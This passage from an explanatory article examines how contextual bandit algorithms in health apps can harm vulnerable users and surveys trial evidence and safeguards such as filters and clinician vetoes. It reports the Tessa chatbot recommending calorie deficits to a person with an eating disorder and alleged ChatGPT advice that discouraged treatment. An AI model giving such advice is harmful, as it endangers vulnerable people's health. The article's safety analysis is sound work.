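When users share a model, one group's data affect how much the algorithm explores on another. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) asked whether adding a majority to the data can make a minority worse off. Their example of drivers and two bridges translates directly to exercise. Suppose that 95% of users can do only a chair routine, 4.75% can do only a pool class, and 0.25% can do either. The last two groups are the minority.

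If LinUCB learns from everyone, it soon has far more data on the chair routine. The pool class keeps the larger bonus, so LinUCB sends the few people who can do either to the pool. If it learns from the minority alone, most of its data are about the pool class, so it gives those same people the chair routine. The majority's data harm the minority when the chair routine is better and help them when the pool class is better.

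Raghavan et al. proved that, in the harmful case, the minority's expected regret stays below a constant if LinUCB learns from the minority alone, but grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ if it learns from everyone. In the helpful case, the two results are reversed. If the two options are equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm, not just LinUCB, has an expected minority regret of at least the order of $\sqrt T$. The difference between the options is set at $1/\sqrt T$, which is too small for $T$ results to reliably show which is better.

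That assumption also limits the theorem's practical importance. With a million users, the difference is 0.001 and about 2,500 people have a choice, so together they can lose at most about 2.5 units of reward. The model also assumes that an option works equally well for both groups, who differ only in which options they can use. The theorem proves that more data can make a standard algorithm's choices worse for some people, but not that anyone suffers a large loss.

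Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the options depends on a fixed number of decisions. They argue that if the gap stays the same and the programme runs indefinitely, the majority's data can only help the minority, apart from losses too small to matter in the long run. But a health programme does not run indefinitely, and early losses still affect the people in it.

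Baek and Farias's own result is more relevant to vulnerable users. In their simulation, two groups share one doubtful option, worth 0, and each has a better option of its own, worth 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. A UCB algorithm tries the shared option on group A whenever its upper bound rises above 0.5. Each trial pushes the bound down again, so it hardly ever reaches 0.7, the level at which group B would get the option. Over 3,000 decisions, group B almost never received the shared option after the first 200 or so. Baek and Farias prove that under any algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worst gains at most a negligible amount from sharing data, while the other group learns from trials that gave the first group a worse option.

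Group A does no worse than it would alone, so the unfairness is in how the benefit is divided. This division is efficient in terms of regret, because each trial adds 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B. But lost reward may be a poor measure of danger. People with severe pain may have only mediocre alternatives, so a trial on them loses little reward, yet the same exercise may injure them more easily.

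Baek and Farias also applied their theory to records of about 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose varies widely. They calculated what a regret-minimising algorithm would do in the long run, without using it to dose patients. When they grouped patients by race, one of three groups bore 90% of the total regret. A fairer division cut that group's regret by about a quarter and raised the total by only 1%. When they grouped patients by age, those under 70 bore 87%, so the group that seems most fragile does not always bear the most regret. The calculation did not use LinUCB, which could divide the regret differently.

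Protecting a group from all exploration also has drawbacks. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that always giving everyone the treatment that appears best may slow learning and create other forms of unfairness, because some groups then lack evidence about what works for them.

### When the reward hides the harm

In the cases so far, a harmful suggestion has earned a low reward, and the algorithm has eventually responded. This correction fails if the harm does not lower the recorded reward.

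The reward is a proxy for health, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a patient who replaced pills with street drugs would have received PowerED's best score. Similarly, if a programme rewards steps, suggesting a workout to a user who exercises compulsively may earn a reward of 0.9. Telling the app about the user's eating disorder would then make matters worse, because the algorithm would learn that workout suggestions earn especially high rewards for people with eating disorders, not just high rewards on average.

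A separate measure of safety could reveal the conflict, but a standard bandit learns from a single reward. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) found no earlier contextual bandit for such trials that effectively combined benefit and safety. It adds that methods that handle several outcomes typically treat them as equally important.

When harm is delayed, the algorithm can attribute it to the wrong option. Suppose LinUCB tries a workout for the first time in a flare. The workout feels good and gets a reward of 0.6, but it leaves the user exhausted for the next three days. These are ordinary days, so LinUCB suggests breathing, which gets 0.2 each day instead of its usual 0.5. The algorithm attributes the 0.6 to the workout and the three low rewards to breathing. Breathing's score on an ordinary day falls from 0.691 to 0.644, just below the workout's 0.648,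 so on the fourth day the algorithm suggests a workout. The workout's estimated reward in a flare has also overtaken breathing's, at 0.516 compared with 0.491.

Harm that appears after a longer delay is even harder to trace to a suggestion. An overuse injury may appear after dozens of suggestions, and a relapse may come after the programme has ended. A contextual bandit does not model how its choices affect later contexts, so it treats a user's worsened condition as a new context and searches for the best option from there.

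Some harmed users stop reporting. In the original example, two rewards of 0 made LinUCB switch to breathing, at least for a time. If the injured users send no report and the system skips the update, the workout keeps its score of 1.452, and LinUCB suggests it to every person in a flare. Shrinking the bonus as soon as the algorithm makes a choice would stop this after four people, but the estimate would remain at 0.429 because the harm was never recorded.

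Harm is harder to detect when only some of the people harmed fail to report. Suppose the workout earns 0.7 for seven people in ten and injures the other three, who would each report a 0. Its true average is 0.49, slightly below breathing's 0.5. If two of the three injured people never report, the recorded average rises to 4.9/8, or 0.61, and the workout looks better than breathing. The danger is realistic because patients in PowerED sent no reports in more than a quarter of patient-weeks, and the gaps in PEARL's data were not random. Recording every missing report as 0 would account for these injuries, but it would also penalise any option sent when people are busy.

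### A rare injury behind a good average

Even complete and immediate reports may not be enough, because a bandit compares averages. Suppose that breathing always earns 0.5. The workout earns 0.6 in 499 cases out of 500, and in the remaining case it causes a serious injury, which the system records as 0. The workout's average is

$$0.998\times0.6+0.002\times0=0.5988$$

If only the reward matters, the workout is the right choice. Across 10,000 suggestions, it gains almost 1,000 units of reward and injures about 20 people. The algorithm's regret is zero, so regret does not reveal the harm. The confidence interval would not reveal it either, because it measures uncertainty about the average reward and narrows as injuries accumulate at the expected rate.

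A short trial could easily miss the problem. The probability of seeing no injury is 82% in the first 100 workouts and 37% in the first 500. These probabilities are the same if all the injuries occur in the 1% of users who have a certain undiagnosed condition, even though those users then face a one in five risk of injury per workout.

The designers could give an injury a large negative reward. To make breathing the better option here, they would have to score an injury at about −50, on a scale where the two exercises normally differ by 0.1. But the noise term $R$ in a valid confidence set depends on the range of possible rewards. With rewards between −50 and 1, $R$ is 25.5 instead of 0.5, which makes the main part of the bonus 51 times as large. UCB would then explore far more, unless the designers handled the injury separately.

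### What a greedy algorithm would do

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, observe that it may be unethical to give a patient anything other than the treatment that currently looks best. A greedy algorithm always chooses that treatment. The table compares it with LinUCB in the cases above and in a variant where the workout has earned 0.55 on ordinary days instead of 0.45.

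| Case | LinUCB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workout untried in flares, 0.45 on ordinary days | Suggests it twice, then returns to it later | Never suggests it in a flare |
| Workout untried in flares, 0.55 on ordinary days | Suggests it twice, then returns to it later | Suggests it once |
| The same, but injured users do not report | Suggests it in every flare | Suggests it in every flare |
| New option added to a running programme, ordinary day | Suggests it at once | Never suggests it |
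| Pain level 9, with data only from levels 1 to 3 | Suggests the workout | Suggests the workout |
| Hidden eating disorder, or one injury in 500 | Settles on the workout | Keeps the workout once its average is higher |

Only the harm in the first row and any harm from the new option are due entirely to exploration. In the second row, the greedy algorithm also makes a harmful suggestion, because it predicts that a workout that does well on ordinary days will do well in a flare, but a single reward of 0 corrects this prediction. In the other cases, the harm comes from the model, the context or the reward, and setting $\alpha$ to zero would not remove it.

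*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) warns that exploring a lot can worsen short-term outcomes if some suggestions carry more burden or risk than others. It suggests that programmes consider exploring less in higher-risk settings.

The proofs that a greedy algorithm does well with varied users rely on conditions that a health programme may not meet. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) assumes that small random variations affect every feature of every context, but a yes-or-no fact such as a pregnancy or a heart condition does not vary in this way. Their earlier paper proves that under such conditions a greedy algorithm also nearly eliminates the harm that a majority's data can do to a minority. Bastani and colleagues' proof uses a different condition, which according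 to the 2020 paper implies that each of two options is the better one for a fixed share of users, but in a flare the workout may not be better for anyone.

Without enough variety, a greedy algorithm can do lasting harm that exploration would prevent. Suppose a programme has just started, all estimates are zero, and the first person in a flare gets the workout. It makes the pain worse but still earns a reward of 0.2. The workout's estimate in a flare is now 0.133 and breathing's is 0, so a greedy algorithm suggests the workout again, and keeps doing so in every flare as long as the rewards stay above zero. LinUCB gives the workout a score of 0.950 and the untried breathing exercise 1.414, so the second person gets the breathing exercise. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) concludes more generally that when each option has its own weights,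 a greedy algorithm needs some initial data on every option before any useful guarantee applies.

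## Is there evidence that vulnerable users have been harmed?

The main reports of four trials of bandits in health programmes (PowerED, PEARL, DIAMANTE and REINFORCE) describe no case in which exploration harmed a patient. However, none of them states that nobody was harmed, and they give no results for adverse events, which are unwanted medical occurrences during a study, whatever the cause. The closest evidence of harm comes from other kinds of software, particularly software used by people with eating disorders.

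### What the bandit trials recorded

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, which tested daily text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. A contextual bandit chose features of each message, such as whether it mentioned loved ones or warned about the consequences of missing doses. The reward was the share of the day's doses the person had taken, as measured by electronic pill bottles. Over six months, people in the bandit group took 74% of their doses, compared with 68% in a group that got no such messages.

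For each bandit, the table shows how many people received its choices and the closest thing to a record of harm in the main reports.

| Trial | People in the bandit group | Length | Adverse events | Nearest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerED | 228 | 12 weeks | Not reported | 46 people asked for fewer monitoring calls |
| PEARL | 3,403 (1,993 analysed) | 60 days | Not reported | Withdrawals and message ratings |
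| DIAMANTE | 55 analysed | 24 weeks | Not reported | Missing step data |
| REINFORCE | 29 | 6 months | Not reported | One person did not complete follow-up |

Trial teams sometimes report adverse events in a supplement or a registry entry, so the events may have been recorded even if the main report doesn't mention them.

The 46 people in PowerED found the automated calls a burden. Everyone got these calls whatever session the algorithm chose, so this burden is not evidence about exploration. The calls included a question about recent health care, which could have picked up some emergencies. But according to Piette, that question was for patients who reported taking no opioids in the past 24 hours, and was meant to make their calls as long as everyone else's.

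In PEARL, 13.5% of the group without messages withdrew, compared with 10.6% of the three groups that got them. This is some evidence that the messages did not drive many people away. However, Lee and colleagues suspect that people without messages realised they were in the comparison group, which may have raised their withdrawal rate. Users could also give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 21% of the ratings for messages about opportunities in the user's surroundings were negative, against 10% for messages about the user's ability to exercise. The rating alone doesn't show whether a thumbs-down for a suggestion to take the stairs came from someone who has no stairs or someone with a bad knee.

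DIAMANTE's main analysis required at least 28 days of step data, so it would have left out a participant who hurt a foot in the second week and stopped carrying the phone. Staff called people whose phones had sent nothing for more than three days, and could have heard about injuries then. But the calls were for fixing technical problems, and Aguilera and colleagues don't report what people told them.

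The messages were mild, but some, such as "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal", could have discouraged a person with depression. The algorithm also learned to skip the daily feedback message less often, leaving it out 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% when the choice was random. Estimated daily steps, the trial's main measure, rose by 19% in the bandit group and by 1.6% in the group with random messages. Aguilera and colleagues give depression scores only for the start of the trial, so their paper can't show whether anyone's mood got worse as their steps increased.

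In REINFORCE, the algorithm first favoured messages that warned of the consequences of missing doses, then used fewer of them. Lauffenburger and colleagues interpret the change as learning, but they do not report whether the early warnings distressed anyone. They also do not report how often participants had low blood sugar, which some diabetes drugs can cause. Some participants could have been at risk, because the trial accepted people who used insulin as well as tablets.

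Arévalo Avalos and colleagues found that average anxiety scores had fallen by 24% by the end of StayWell, the text-message programme for mental health. Average depression scores also fell. These averages don't show how many people got worse. People who received only mood questions answered more of them than people who also received tips, possibly because the extra messages were tiring.

These trials tested options that were unlikely to cause serious injury, and most excluded some of the people at greatest risk. The same is true of much earlier research. Lee and colleagues report that previous studies of personalised digital programmes for physical activity typically had between 13 and 220 participants, with a median below 100. One study listed in their preprint used a learning algorithm to choose whole exercise sessions, which could injure someone more easily than a text message could, but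 its 62 participants were healthy adults.

### What zero events would prove

Even a trial that looked carefully for harm and found none would leave room for a substantial risk. Suppose that each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of being harmed, and that the trial detects every case. The probability of seeing no cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit on the risk is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

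$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. PowerED's bandit group had 228 people, which gives a limit of 3/228, or about 1.3%. This is only arithmetic for a group of that size, since PowerED did not report that it had looked for adverse events and found none.

A risk of 1.3% would mean 1,300 people harmed in a programme with 100,000 users. A trial would need about 3,000 people, none of them harmed, to lower the upper limit on the risk to 0.1%. If PEARL's team had checked everyone in the analysed bandit group and found no harm, the upper limit would have been 0.15%. That limit would apply to two months of messages for Fitbit users aged 22 to 60, not to a programme for frail patients or one that prescribes workouts.

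The limit is much higher for small groups within a trial. With no cases among the 48 people who had the highest misuse scores in PowerED, it would be about 6%. If 1% of users have some undiagnosed condition, a trial of 228 people includes about two of them on average, and one trial in ten includes none. If there are exactly two and neither is harmed, the exact formula gives a limit of 78%, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about how dangerous the programme is for such people.

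The limit rises further if some harm goes undetected. If half of the people harmed stop reporting and are never counted, the limit for 228 people doubles to 2.6%.

### Trials that asked about harm

When trial staff ask participants about adverse effects, they usually hear of some. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* describes two randomised trials of an online treatment that did not use a bandit. In the first, 7 of 52 people who got the treatment reported adverse effects, as did 8 of 50 on a waiting list. In the second, the figures were 20 of 124 and 21 of 124. At similar rates, a trial of PowerED's size (228 people) would produce between 30 and 40 reports, so it is unlikely that it would have nothing to report if its staff had asked the same question.

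The waiting-list figures also show why a comparison group is necessary. About one person in six reported an adverse effect without having received the treatment. Without this group, a reader might have blamed the treatment for problems that were just as common among untreated people.

In a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Linardon and colleagues found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events. Among the few app groups with suitable data, about 7% of people deteriorated, and the rate was not significantly different in the comparison groups. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression* reviewed 12 trials of a therapy that encourages people to take up rewarding activities. The participants had depression and another chronic illness, which makes them similar to those in DIAMANTE, but only three of the trials supplied data on adverse events.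 In one of these, in Peru, depression worsened in 2.8% of the therapy group and 5.1% of the comparison group, and suicidal thoughts increased in 3.7% and 7.4%, respectively. There is no sign in that trial that the therapy caused harm, although some people got worse while receiving it.

Older people are the most obvious group that advice to exercise might injure. *Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults* covers programmes for people who are frail or have lost muscle, and found inconsistent reporting across 34 studies. Studies that gave the severity classed 15 of 138 events as serious in the programme groups, and 3 of 58 in the comparison groups. These counts can't show that the programmes were more dangerous, because many studies left out the severity. The average number of events per person was nearly the same, at 0.15 and 0.14. No study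 described any safety monitoring beyond general oversight by the researchers.

Even deaths can be hard to interpret. *Effectiveness and safety of self-management interventions for improving glycemic control*, a review of diabetes programmes in sub-Saharan Africa, includes a trial that compared automated educational text messages with sham messages. Over 12 months, 19 people (3.4%) died in the educational message group and 16 (2.9%) in the sham group. The review records no adverse events related to the messages. Based on the percentages, each group had about 550 people, so the 95% interval for the effect of the educational messages runs roughly from 1.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.5 more. Deaths among people with diabetes are common enough that a small effect in either direction could go unnoticed.

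A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the risk of a rarer harm, such as an injury that affects 1% of people anyway. Of the four bandit trials, only PEARL enrolled that many people per group, and its analysis included fewer than 2,300 in each.

### Tessa and calorie-tracking apps

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity. Researchers designed it to guide people through a prevention programme using replies written in advance. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the chatbot in 2022, with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and body shape fell more among women who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list, at both three and six months.

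The charity withdrew Tessa in 2023, after the activist Sharon Maxwell published advice the chatbot had given her. It had recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, which could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, told the US broadcaster NPR that an upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. The encouraging trial results therefore came from a different version of the system. The case is good evidence that the chatbot made unsuitable suggestions, but nobody has established how many people received such advice or became ill after following it.

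Tessa was not a bandit and did not explore. A bandit restricted to clinician-approved messages could not have composed that diet advice, but it could send an approved message about counting calories to a user with an eating disorder if it had no data on the disorder. The case also shows that a charity with expert knowledge of a vulnerable group can run a system that gives that group unsuitable advice, and learn of it from a member of the public.

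The evidence on calorie and fitness trackers covers people's experiences over a longer time. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (*Eating Behaviors*, 2017) surveyed 105 people diagnosed with an eating disorder. About three quarters had used the calorie-tracking app MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. Simpson and Mazzeo (*Eating Behaviors*, 2017) found that, among 493 college students, those who tracked calories had more concerns about eating and restricted their food more than those who did not.

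Both studies were surveys, so they can't establish that the apps caused the symptoms. Someone who already restricts food has an obvious reason to download a calorie counter. The users' own accounts are some evidence of an effect, because people with an eating disorder may be able to describe the role an app played in it, but they can't know how the illness would have developed without the app.

A randomised trial found no such harm in women at low risk of an eating disorder. In 2021, Hahn and colleagues reported assigning 200 undergraduate women who had not recently been tracking their diet either to use MyFitnessPal for about a month or not to use it. They found no effect on eating disorder risk. This result is consistent with the app being harmless for most people but harmful for some of those with an eating disorder. Testing that directly would mean asking vulnerable people to use an app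 that might make them ill, which an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse.

Trackers differ from bandits because the user decides what to record, and basic tracking does not choose an intervention or learn from the result. The studies are still relevant to programmes that reward steps or weight loss, since their repeated suggestions could encourage the same behaviour. The studies do not estimate how often that happens.

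### How harm from automated advice comes to light

Tessa's advice became public because one user recognised it as dangerous and had a record of it. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two other complaints, both lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a man in Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the other, a woman in Seattle died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication, and her family alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. These are allegations, and they can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. In a March 2026 poll cited by Tanatarova, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, but nobody knows how many of them were harmed and never complained.

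Harm from a bandit's suggestion would be harder for a user to recognise than harm from a chatbot's advice. If a chatbot tells someone with epilepsy to stop taking medication, any neurologist can judge that advice from the transcript. A suggestion such as "try a brisk walk this afternoon" looks harmless, and whether it was unsuitable depends on facts about that person on that day.

It would be harder still to show that exploration was responsible. Suppose a user of the hypothetical pain programme is injured during a workout. An investigator would first need to establish that the workout caused the injury, then check the algorithm's calculations from when it suggested the workout to see whether a greedy algorithm would have suggested it too. None of the four main trial reports matches individual harms to the algorithm's calculations in this way, so exploration could have harmed a user in any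 of the trials without the report showing it.

Some researchers have started to plan for possible harm. The protocol for *MoveMentor*, a trial of an exercise app that uses a contextual bandit, includes learning about "potential downsides" among its expected contributions. *A pragmatic randomized control trial and realist evaluation*, the protocol for a trial of an online self-help programme for people seeking specialised mental health care, is more specific. Its team defined adverse events in advance, including psychiatric admissions, emergency visits, use of crisis services, increased suicidal thoughts and deaths, and planned to compare them between the groups. Independent experts were to review the available data after 150 and 500 people had completed three months. The team also planned to use health administrative records, which can include a hospital admission even if the patient has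 stopped using the programme and answering its questions.

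## What can be ruled out before the algorithm chooses?

Harm from a suggestion is hard to trace afterwards, so programmes often try to prevent it by shortening the list of options before the algorithm ranks them. They can exclude certain users, approve each option in advance, remove an option in contexts where it may be dangerous, or limit how hard and how often people exercise. They can also let the user or a clinician refuse a suggestion.

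### Filtering the list

LinUCB can work with a different list at every decision. Li and colleagues needed this at Yahoo, where editors kept adding and removing stories. If $F(x_t)$ is the set of options that the programme's rules permit in context $x_t$, the algorithm picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in F(x_t)}\Big(x_t^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top A_a^{-1}x_t}\Big)$$

Filtering changes only the set of options, not the score or the updates. Li and colleagues report that the algorithm works well when this set changes, although they state their regret bound for a fixed set. Designers should measure regret against the best permitted option. Otherwise, avoiding a dangerous option that earns a high reward would count as a loss.

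The pain programme needs only one rule, which removes the interval workout during a flare and leaves breathing as the only option. The rule prevents all three bad suggestions in the first 18 flares and the two later ones. It works for any value of $\alpha$ and does not depend on injured users reporting what happened. On ordinary days the ranking works as before.

The drawback is that the programme never learns whether a workout might help in a flare. The workout's uncertainty bonus in a flare also stays large, so if a software fault disables the rule, the workout ranks first in the next flare. A coding error in StayWell, for example, sent 97 people the wrong messages.

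The filter also has to act before the ranking. Suppose the system lets LinUCB choose the workout, then blocks it and sends nothing. LinUCB receives no result, so the workout keeps its score of 1.452, LinUCB chooses it again in every flare, and nobody in a flare gets the breathing exercise. If the system sends the breathing exercise instead but credits the reward of 0.5 to the workout, the workout's estimate in a flare rises from 0.429 to 0.465, although nobody did the workout. The system must therefore record what the person received.

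### Screening people and approving content

Screening a person out rules out every intervention for them at once. Trials of digital therapy rely heavily on this kind of screening. Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, cite reviews in which 60% to 90% of trials for depression and anxiety had exclusion criteria based on suicide risk.

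The Physical Activity Readiness Questionnaire is a common screening tool for exercise, which people fill in themselves to find out whether they should see a health professional first. Joy and Pescatello (2016), in *Pre-exercise screening*, cite an estimate that 1% of those who complete the current version need a doctor's assessment. They suspect the true figure could be higher, because so many adults have high blood pressure or take prescription drugs. They also say there is little evidence that screening prevents heart problems during exercise, and that it may discourage people from starting.

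The American College of Sports Medicine has simplified its rules on medical clearance for exercise to avoid unnecessary checks. Joy and Pescatello explain that clearance now depends on how active the person already is, whether they have a relevant disease or symptoms, and how hard they want to exercise. An inactive person with known heart disease should get clearance before starting. Someone with the same disease who has no symptoms and already exercises regularly needs clearance only for vigorous exercise.

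Rules of this type suit a bandit because they can apply to one option at a time. For the regular exerciser with heart disease, the pain programme could remove the interval workout until a doctor approved it, but keep a moderate walk available. A questionnaire that only admits or rejects people would have to allow both activities or neither.

*Determining patient eligibility for a physical activity referral scheme* describes how one team compiled such rules as a list of reasons not to refer a patient for exercise, then applied the list to health records. The team started from the College's guidelines and the readiness questionnaire. It also asked seven clinicians, including sports physicians and a bariatric surgeon, what would stop them from making a referral. A filter based on such a list still misses anything that the record leaves out, such as an ankle sprained yesterday.

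Many programmes also check the options themselves, as PEARL's behavioural scientists did with its messages. This keeps out advice that would be bad for everyone, but an approved message can still be unsuitable for some people. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of daily messages about physical activity, some of which came from templates written by psychologists. One template warned that "skipping your 30-minute walk today increases your risk of weight gain". Many people could read that without harm, but it could worsen the fears of someone with an eating disorder. Another template compared users with others in their group. One participant, who enjoyed competition, said this could help or harm them depending on their mood.

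### Suggestions built from a person's own habits

MyBehaviorCBP, a phone app for people with chronic back pain, avoided some unsuitable options by building its list of suggestions from what each user already did. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Mobile Phone–Based Auto-Personalized Physical Activity Recommendations* (Rabbi, Aung and colleagues, 2018) reports that the phone recorded where and when users walked or sat still, and that they entered other exercise by hand. The app grouped recurring activities, such as walking from the office to the bus stop. It suggested continuing them or changing them slightly, for example by walking for three minutes in every hour of sitting.

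The reward favoured gentle activities. For each activity except sitting, it was the number of minutes the user spent on it divided by its metabolic equivalent, which measures how much energy an activity takes compared with resting. If walking takes three times as much energy as resting and a gym session takes six times as much, 30 minutes of walking earns 10 and 30 minutes in the gym earns 5. The team's earlier weight-loss app rewarded calories burned, so it would have given the gym session the higher reward.

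Each day, 80% of the suggestions were those with the highest average reward, and the app picked the other 20% at random from the rest. This is a form of epsilon-greedy, not UCB. The suggested activities could not total more than 60 minutes a day.

Ten people aged 31 to 60 tried the app for five weeks. They received no suggestions in the first week, general suggestions picked at random from an expert's list in the next two, and personalised ones in the last two. With the personalised suggestions, they walked 4.9 minutes more per day (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.9) and followed about one extra suggestion every two days. Their average pain was 0.19 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

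The personalised phase always came last, so some of the gain may be due to practice or the time of year. The pilot was also far too small to establish safety. Even if the team had checked all ten people for harm and found none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of harm would have been 26%.

The app kept suggesting exercise on bad days. Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that moderate exercise can temporarily worsen a flare and that the app should not recommend it then. They propose letting a model or a physiotherapist lower the 60-minute limit, to zero if necessary, when someone needs rest.

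Past activity is a useful guide to what people can do, but a walk they managed last month may be too much during a flare. If someone exercises compulsively, the app would also build more suggestions from their long record of workouts. Restricting suggestions to past activities also makes the list less varied. One participant complained that the advice on most days was to walk slightly farther and play a little more tennis.

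### Giving the user or a clinician the final say

Users often have information that the app lacks, such as that their knee hurts today. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, Nguyen and Lipman, 2025) is the protocol for a trial of how much choice to give them. The web app, Apptivate, offers workouts at three levels of difficulty, which differ in total length and in the rests between exercises. One group chooses its own level, another chooses after seeing a bandit's recommendation, and a third is assigned a level by the bandit. The team planned to recruit 500 university students in early 2026 for ten rounds over about 40 days, after a one-week pilot.

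The trial tests which arrangement leads people to complete more workouts. It can provide little evidence about whether choice protects vulnerable people, because participants must be healthy and pass the readiness questionnaire. Exercise professionals have also checked that the workouts suit healthy adults. The planned analysis compares completed goals, engagement and satisfaction, but the protocol does not list injuries as an outcome. The team also plans a prize lottery that favours people who complete more workouts in a row, which could tempt someone to keep exercising through pain.

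Letting users choose protects them least when the risk itself influences what they choose. A user with a compulsion to exercise may pick the hardest level every time. Caro and colleagues mention a milder version, in which people misjudge their self-control and choose a plan that doesn't work for them. A programme can therefore let users refuse any suggestion and still keep dangerous options off the list they choose from.

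A clinician can also veto the algorithm's choices. Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Gated Decoupled Compositional Bandits*, calls such a check a "pre-execution gate", which can accept, change or veto a choice before it takes effect. Clinician review is feasible for a weekly decision about therapy, but much less feasible for an app that sends several suggestions a day. If 1,000 users each get five suggestions a day and a clinician spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take about 42 hours of work per day.

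Clinicians may also start to approve suggestions by habit. If only one suggestion in 500 is unsuitable, they will seldom need to refuse one, and they may miss it if it looks as harmless as a brisk walk. No study seems to have measured how often clinicians approve a bandit's suggestions by habit. A programme could reduce the workload by asking clinicians to review only demanding exercises, or options with a large uncertainty bonus, and using fixed rules to block the options they would predictably refuse.

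### Rules learned from examples

Sometimes clinicians can judge individual cases but can't write down the rule they use. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) presents a bandit designed for this situation. In a teaching phase, the algorithm proposes options for a series of cases, and a teacher marks each option as allowed or not. Afterwards, the algorithm ranks options by a weighted sum of two scores, one for expected reward and one for how acceptable the option seems under the teacher's rule.

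One study tested an algorithm that learns rules from examples on records of patients taking warfarin. The study used an invented rule that patients with two randomly assigned features must not get the drug. After 50,000 teaching examples, and with a quarter of the weight on reward, the algorithm broke the rule about 75 times per 1,000 choices. A version that applied the rule as an explicit filter never broke it and had similar regret.

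The results were better in a test on film recommendations. With the same weights, the algorithm broke the rules an average of 258 times in 50,000 recommendations after 5,000 randomly chosen examples, and not at all after 100,000. But when it used Thompson sampling to choose what to propose to the teacher, it still broke them 542 times after 100,000 examples. Few health programmes could collect 100,000 judgements from clinicians.

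A weighted sum also never rules anything out completely. Suppose the pain programme combined LinUCB's scores in a flare with a learned permission score between 0 and 1, again giving reward a quarter of the weight. Breathing, with full permission, would score 0.25 × 0.906 + 0.75 = 0.977. The workout would score only 0.363 if its permission score were 0, but 1.038, above breathing, if its permission score were wrongly 0.9. That error could easily occur if the teacher had approved workouts on ordinary days and never seen one proposed in a flare, because a linear model would carry the approval over to flares. When clinicians can state a rule, it is safer to use it as a filter.

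### Language models as writers and filters

Some recent systems use a language model to write the suggestions. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, 54 people, mostly university students, answered a few questions each day for up to 28 days and wrote a short reflection on their situation. The app then picked one of five methods at random to produce a message. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that combined a bandit algorithm with a language model. Thompson sampling picked one of four techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a message using that technique.

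On average, users rated the language model's messages 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for fixed templates. Letting the bandit pick the technique made no significant difference to the ratings of the language model's messages.

The language model could respond to facts that were not in the bandit's context. Users disliked templates partly because the replies ignored what they had written. One user wrote a paragraph and got a request for the number of minutes they had walked. Hofer and colleagues also describe the frustration of getting a generic reply after mentioning the death of a close relative.

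The four templates are easy to check in advance, but a language model can write an unlimited number of messages. When the model worked without the bandit, its instructions were to avoid harmful language and unsupported assumptions, but they didn't list any contraindications. The study measured only helpfulness and motivation, which would not reveal an injury. In PEARL, people avoided this risk by checking the language model's drafts before anyone received them.

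A language model can also be limited to blocking suggestions. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) describes a system in which Thompson sampling proposes a message, and a language model reads what the user has written and decides whether to send it. If the user has written "I twisted my ankle", the app sends nothing. This filter cannot generate dangerous advice. Its only possible mistakes are letting an unsuitable message through and withholding a useful one.

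Karine and Marlin tested the filter on simulated users for up to 50 days. In one scenario, the median total reward, based on steps walked, was 920 with the filter and 623 without it. Some simulated users had injuries that kept them from walking, but the simulation did not include injuries caused by following a message, so the difference does not measure harm avoided.

The filter made some mistakes with ambiguous statements. When a simulated user was "dealing with anxiety", the language model approved the message because it might help. The simulation counted this as an error because it assumed that anxiety kept the user from walking, though a walk might suit many anxious people. Such statements came up in less than 6% of time steps. A wrongly approved message is still sent, so a more cautious design would send nothing when the statement is unclear. With LinUCB, the language model should remove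 options before the ranking, like any other filter.

Newer language models would probably misread fewer statements than the models in these two studies did, but even a model that misread nothing could not account for an injury that the user never mentioned.

### When the risk is not on record

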